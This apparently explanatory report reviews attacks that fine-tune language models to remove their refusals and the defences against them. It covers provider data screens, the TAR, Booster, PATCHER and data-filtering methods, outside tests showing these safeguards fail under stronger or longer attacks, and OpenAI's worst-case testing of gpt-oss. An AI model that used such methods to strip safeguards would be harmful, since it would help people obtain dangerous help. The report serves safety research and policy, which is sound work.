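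*Antibody* had its weakest result on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where the harmfulness rate was still 24.18% and accuracy fell by about three points. The weights in each batch always add up to one, so the weighting can't suppress a batch in which every example is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues varied the harmful share between 5% and 25% in their main tests, whereas Zhan's file was entirely harmful. A competent data screen should catch a file like Zhan's, so screening and *Antibody* would work best together. No commercial service appears to have tested *Antibody*, and the largest model in these experiments had nine billion parameters.

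### Harmless data and failed jobs

Strict checks cause problems for honest customers, some of whom have complained on OpenAI's developer forum. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe for several GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. The customer described the data as clean, had checked them with OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very low threshold, and had used the same file to fine-tune GPT-3.5 without trouble. Another customer there complained of spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later.

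The post-training test has drawn similar complaints. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training a model to plan data analysis. The customer reused a dataset and settings that had previously produced an acceptable model, but this time the model failed the test. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again, which suggests the fault was at least partly OpenAI's.

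Nobody outside OpenAI can check the files behind these complaints, and the complaints don't show how often the checks block harmless data. If the first customer's account is right, OpenAI was screening data for its newer models more strictly than for GPT-3.5, and with something other than its public tool. That would fit with OpenAI trying to fix the weak screen of 2023 and blocking some harmless files as a result.

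### OpenAI winds down its service

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, so it will soon have few new jobs to check. According to *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired, OpenAI closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

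Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, so the wind-down doesn't remove a harmful model that has already passed the checks. OpenAI scheduled the removal of fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models used in the 2023 experiments, for 23 October 2026, early in the wind-down.

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the decision. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, an article on the blog of the software company Tessl, quotes an email to developers. In it, OpenAI wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that fewer customers therefore needed fine-tuning. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Safety isn't mentioned in the timetable or the quoted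 part of the email, and there is no good reason to think the decision was a late response to Zhan's result.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already become less attractive to attackers because it no longer offered the company's best model. The current guide lists only three models for supervised fine-tuning, all from the GPT-4.1 family released in April 2025, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models.

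Other companies have kept selling fine-tuning. Microsoft advertised that it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from April 2026. It promised to offer training until at least the end of September and to keep the resulting models running until 31 March 2027. For GPT-4.1, it plans to continue training until the base model retires. In April, Microsoft (2026) also expanded reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to more than 13 regions. Customers using this method supply a way to grade the model's answers instead of answers for it to copy.

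In May 2026, Sawers reported that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, and that Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. AWS's *Evaluate your RFT model* shows that Amazon's service also includes reinforcement fine-tuning. Most experiments on whether providers' checks work used OpenAI's service, so their results may not apply to Google's or Amazon's.

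### Evidence of real misuse

No provider or government seems to have published a documented case of someone using a fine-tuning API to remove a model's refusals and then using that model to cause harm. The known attacks are researchers' demonstrations, some made with the provider's cooperation.

This is less reassuring than it may seem. Only the provider can see both the training file and the later conversations, and it has little commercial reason to publicise a failure. It also may not recognise an attack that passes every check. Some records may not exist. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict from its safety evaluations and doesn't store training data in connection with them, which protects customers' privacy but leaves investigators with less evidence. If someone did use a fine-tuned model to write a fraudulent email or malware, the victim would have no obvious way to tell which model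 had produced it.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that serious misuse has happened, and a 20% chance that it would have been publicly reported by now if it had. The lack of a report should lower their estimate of misuse only from 50% to about 44%, since $0.5 \times 0.8 / (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5) \approx 0.44$. The 20% is invented, but the true figure would have to be much higher for three years without a report to be strong evidence against misuse.

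Another, less comforting explanation for the silence is that someone who wants a model without refusals can download one. Fine-tuning through a provider would require them to open an account, pay, and hand over evidence of what they were doing.

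## Open-weight release and tests of tamper-resistant safeguards

Governments have to decide whether closed models that customers can fine-tune need different rules from open ones.

### The open and closed labels

In a January 2024 policy brief for Stanford HAI, Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued that the distinction between open and closed models gets too much attention. The brief drew on Qi's fine-tuning experiments from the previous autumn. OpenAI had argued that a model should not count as high-risk if its provider forbids high-risk uses, checks for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. Henderson and colleagues replied that fine-tuning services undermine those precautions, because a customer can remove the refusals as easily and cheaply as someone who has downloaded an open model. They advised policymakers to concentrate on how people use models, on sharing information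 and on reducing risks, whether a model is open or closed.

The usual reply is that the provider of a closed model keeps some control even after fine-tuning removes the model's refusals. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't screen their queries, cut off their access or recall the copy.

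Both sides can be right, because the brief is about how easily refusals come off and the reply is about what anyone can do next. The reply seems the stronger of the two as a guide to policy. The brief's own advice, to oversee downstream use, is much easier to follow when a provider can see that use. But a provider's powers reduce risk only if the provider uses them well, and OpenAI's data screen was weak in 2023. (The brief's argument also applies only to closed models that customers can fine-tune, and OpenAI is now winding that service down.)

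A third view is that a release should be judged mainly by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with existing models. This risk is small if attackers can already download an equally capable model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took this view in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which assessed OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do so little about an open model once it is out.

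Wallace and colleagues also point out the weakness of this view. If each new open model scores three points above the best earlier one on a test of dangerous skills, no single release looks like a large step, but ten releases add 30 points. They conclude that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Developers lose control of a model when they release its weights, but they can try to build tamper-resistant safeguards into the weights beforehand. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known example, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

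The method starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or the suppression of some dangerous subject. The developer then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, measures how far the safeguard has failed, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this for 750 rounds in their main experiments. In symbols, they looked for weights $\theta$ that solve

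$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\ L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term measures how badly the safeguard fails, on average, after a simulated attack. The second measures the damage to the model's ordinary abilities before any attack, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would affect the model after all 64 steps may not be feasible, so TAR takes the correction that would help the attacked model and applies it to the original one.

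The safeguard's success depended heavily on how its training defined a failed attack. An earlier approach tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to make that loss jump during the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained to make the attacked model's predictions about dangerous text as uncertain as possible, and this eventually held up throughout the simulated attack.

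They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, using multiple-choice questions on weapons-related subjects, where guessing would score 25%. The scores after attack are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Other subjects, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
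| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods, which let biosecurity accuracy recover to between 61% and 66%. But the defence also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Zhan's attack, the kind the defence was meant to stop, lowered GPT-4's score on a similar exam by less than one point.

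TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, adversarial prompts got harmful answers from the TAR model 63.9% of the time, versus 72.5% for the ordinary model, and the TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. This test is the more relevant one because Zhan's result was about refusals, and the gain is small. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR held up unevenly against learning rates not used in its training and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

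### Tests by outsiders

Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues soon retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They warned against relying too heavily on such methods. Changing the random seed, which an attacker can do without special insight, was enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests. So was changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data.

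Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran a broader test on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR. The team used nine kinds of tampering: six that fine-tuned the model harmfully, two that fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one that altered its internal activity while it ran. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10% of its original value, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%.

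They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Every model had a worst-case average above 0.74. A model could reach the same average by giving middling answers to every request or by giving excellent answers to most and refusing the rest, so the score isn't the percentage of requests answered.

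TAR lowered the worst case for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. However, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and part came from answers in the wrong format. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's abilities but lowered the worst case by just 0.01.

Model size doesn't seem to explain the result. In a smaller test, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 harmful examples, and its score reached 0.93.

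The developers of these defences had reported much better results, partly because they had tested against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside tests found that the best methods withstood several hundred. The developers also used different data and measures of harm, so a defence could do well only on the test its designers had in mind.

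In one *TamperBench* experiment, the team tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster cut the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of Booster or the other defence tested kept any model's score below 0.82. Booster may still be useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service and limits what customers can do, but it is of little use once the weights are public.

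TAR's best results were for suppressing knowledge, while *TamperBench* measured willingness to answer harmful requests. Tamirisa's own figures on refusals were already poor, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

### Longer attacks and longer defences

An attacker can also keep training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed 15 defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for example one who moves the weights only a short distance or trains for only a few steps. The defender has to fix that limit before release, with no control over how long an attacker trains afterwards.

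The 15 defences follow two broad strategies. Some try to stop harmful training from working. Others let it work but try to make the model lose its general abilities too, so that the attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences, covering both strategies, on four models. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates, and measured it at 21 points during training.

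In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase in the StrongREJECT score, 0.372, is more informative than that count, because the smallest increase was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference after three epochs: the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

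One exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the score of a model named Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout. But VAA had already reduced Zephyr's score on general tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. Each run also used only one random seed, and the attack lasted only three epochs, so a longer one might have broken VAA too.

If defences fail because they simulate short attacks, the obvious remedy is to simulate longer ones. In TAR this is expensive, because each defensive step needs a new simulated attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs an attack of 300 steps, records the total change $\delta$ that the attack made to the weights, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 defensive steps. The defensive training minimises

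$$\alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model gives safe responses. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the model has to behave well both as released and with the attacker's change added.

In the main test, the researchers attacked a defended model with 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 steps, using 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. On one set of harmful requests, the harmfulness rate was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER also cut the rate by more than half on two other sets. The benefit was smaller when the attack used data unlike that in the simulated attacks. With the least favourable data, the rate on the first set was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER also became less effective as the attacker's dataset grew, and extending the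 simulated attacks beyond 300 steps brought diminishing returns.

PATCHER's developers ran these tests themselves, so the lesson of *TamperBench* applies to the results, and it may also apply to how they tested rival methods. TAR scored 91.2% in the same comparison, far worse than using no special defence. TAR may have a real fault, or the developers may have put more effort into tuning their own method than a competitor's. The results support the idea that simulating longer attacks helps, but an attacker with the weights can still choose different data and train for longer.

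### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

All these methods try to control a model that already has dangerous knowledge or abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from acquiring the knowledge. They filtered out documents about biology that someone might misuse, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

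The filter first searched for terms that another language model had listed from papers on the subject. It could then pass any document with at least two of those terms to a small classifier, which determined whether it was removed. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every such document, about 8% of the pretraining data. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

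The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of weapons-related biology, and they lost nothing on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary text, which quickly undid those defences, did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

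The likely reason is that the attacker has to teach the filtered model something new. Fine-tuning can restore a suppressed behaviour with a handful of examples, but it can't reveal facts the model never learned. The attacker therefore needs good data as well as computing time. The dataset O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, yet the dataset and its tests cost their makers more than $200,000.

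Filtering has two serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. Adding a second defence helped with this, but nothing the team tried survived fine-tuning combined with supplied information. (Someone who can find the information by searching may not need the model much, which makes this weakness less alarming than it sounds.)

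The other limit is that filtering doesn't preserve refusals. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts found in few documents, but not from learning a general willingness to comply. If so, filtering can't prevent fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals, as Zhan's team did with GPT-4. It could only make the resulting model less dangerous in subjects the developer had filtered thoroughly.

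The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biological skill. Halving the data is much milder than O'Brien and colleagues' filtering, so the two results are compatible. Neither shows how well strict filtering would work in a large, capable model.

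### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss in August 2025. It assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and tested how dangerous the model would then be. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which would still be too small to build such a model from scratch.

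They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. Then they trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from other companies. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

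The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals. Removing refusals could add little in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the test tasks. The hacking version still scored below o3, and no model solved any of the more realistic network exercises without hints.

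OpenAI released the weights after its safety advisory group reviewed this work and agreed that the model did not reach the High threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

Testing a model after harmful fine-tuning is a better basis for a release decision than counting the original model's refusals, which an attacker can remove. The test isn't conclusive, though. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better data or tools might have made the fine-tuned model more capable. They also didn't give the other open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss's advance over them look larger than it was. And OpenAI was judging its own product. The larger problem is that the method can only show that a model is too weak to be very dangerous. Wallace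 and colleagues expected that, if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High threshold, and that developers would then need new safeguards.

### Open-weight practice in late 2026

A month before the gpt-oss study, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reported no public evidence that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models after removing the safeguards. Some developers now take more care. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it commits to robust safety testing and to releasing models in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. It describes separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as a subject for research, not something it can already do.

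One developer's caution has little effect on what others release. In the *Scientific American* article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall writes that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic published a report in September 2026 arguing that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models. Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models, and he also has a commercial interest because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips they run on.

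The capability gap between open and closed models gives little protection. In October, the eight highest-scoring models on one public leaderboard were all closed, but open models trailed by only a few months. OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss depended on that model's abilities in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026.

An attacker also does not need to know how to fine-tune, because ready-made models without refusals are usually available. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The site has since taken down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many of the others remain. The figure counts uploads rather than harmful uses, and some people want such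 models for research or fiction.
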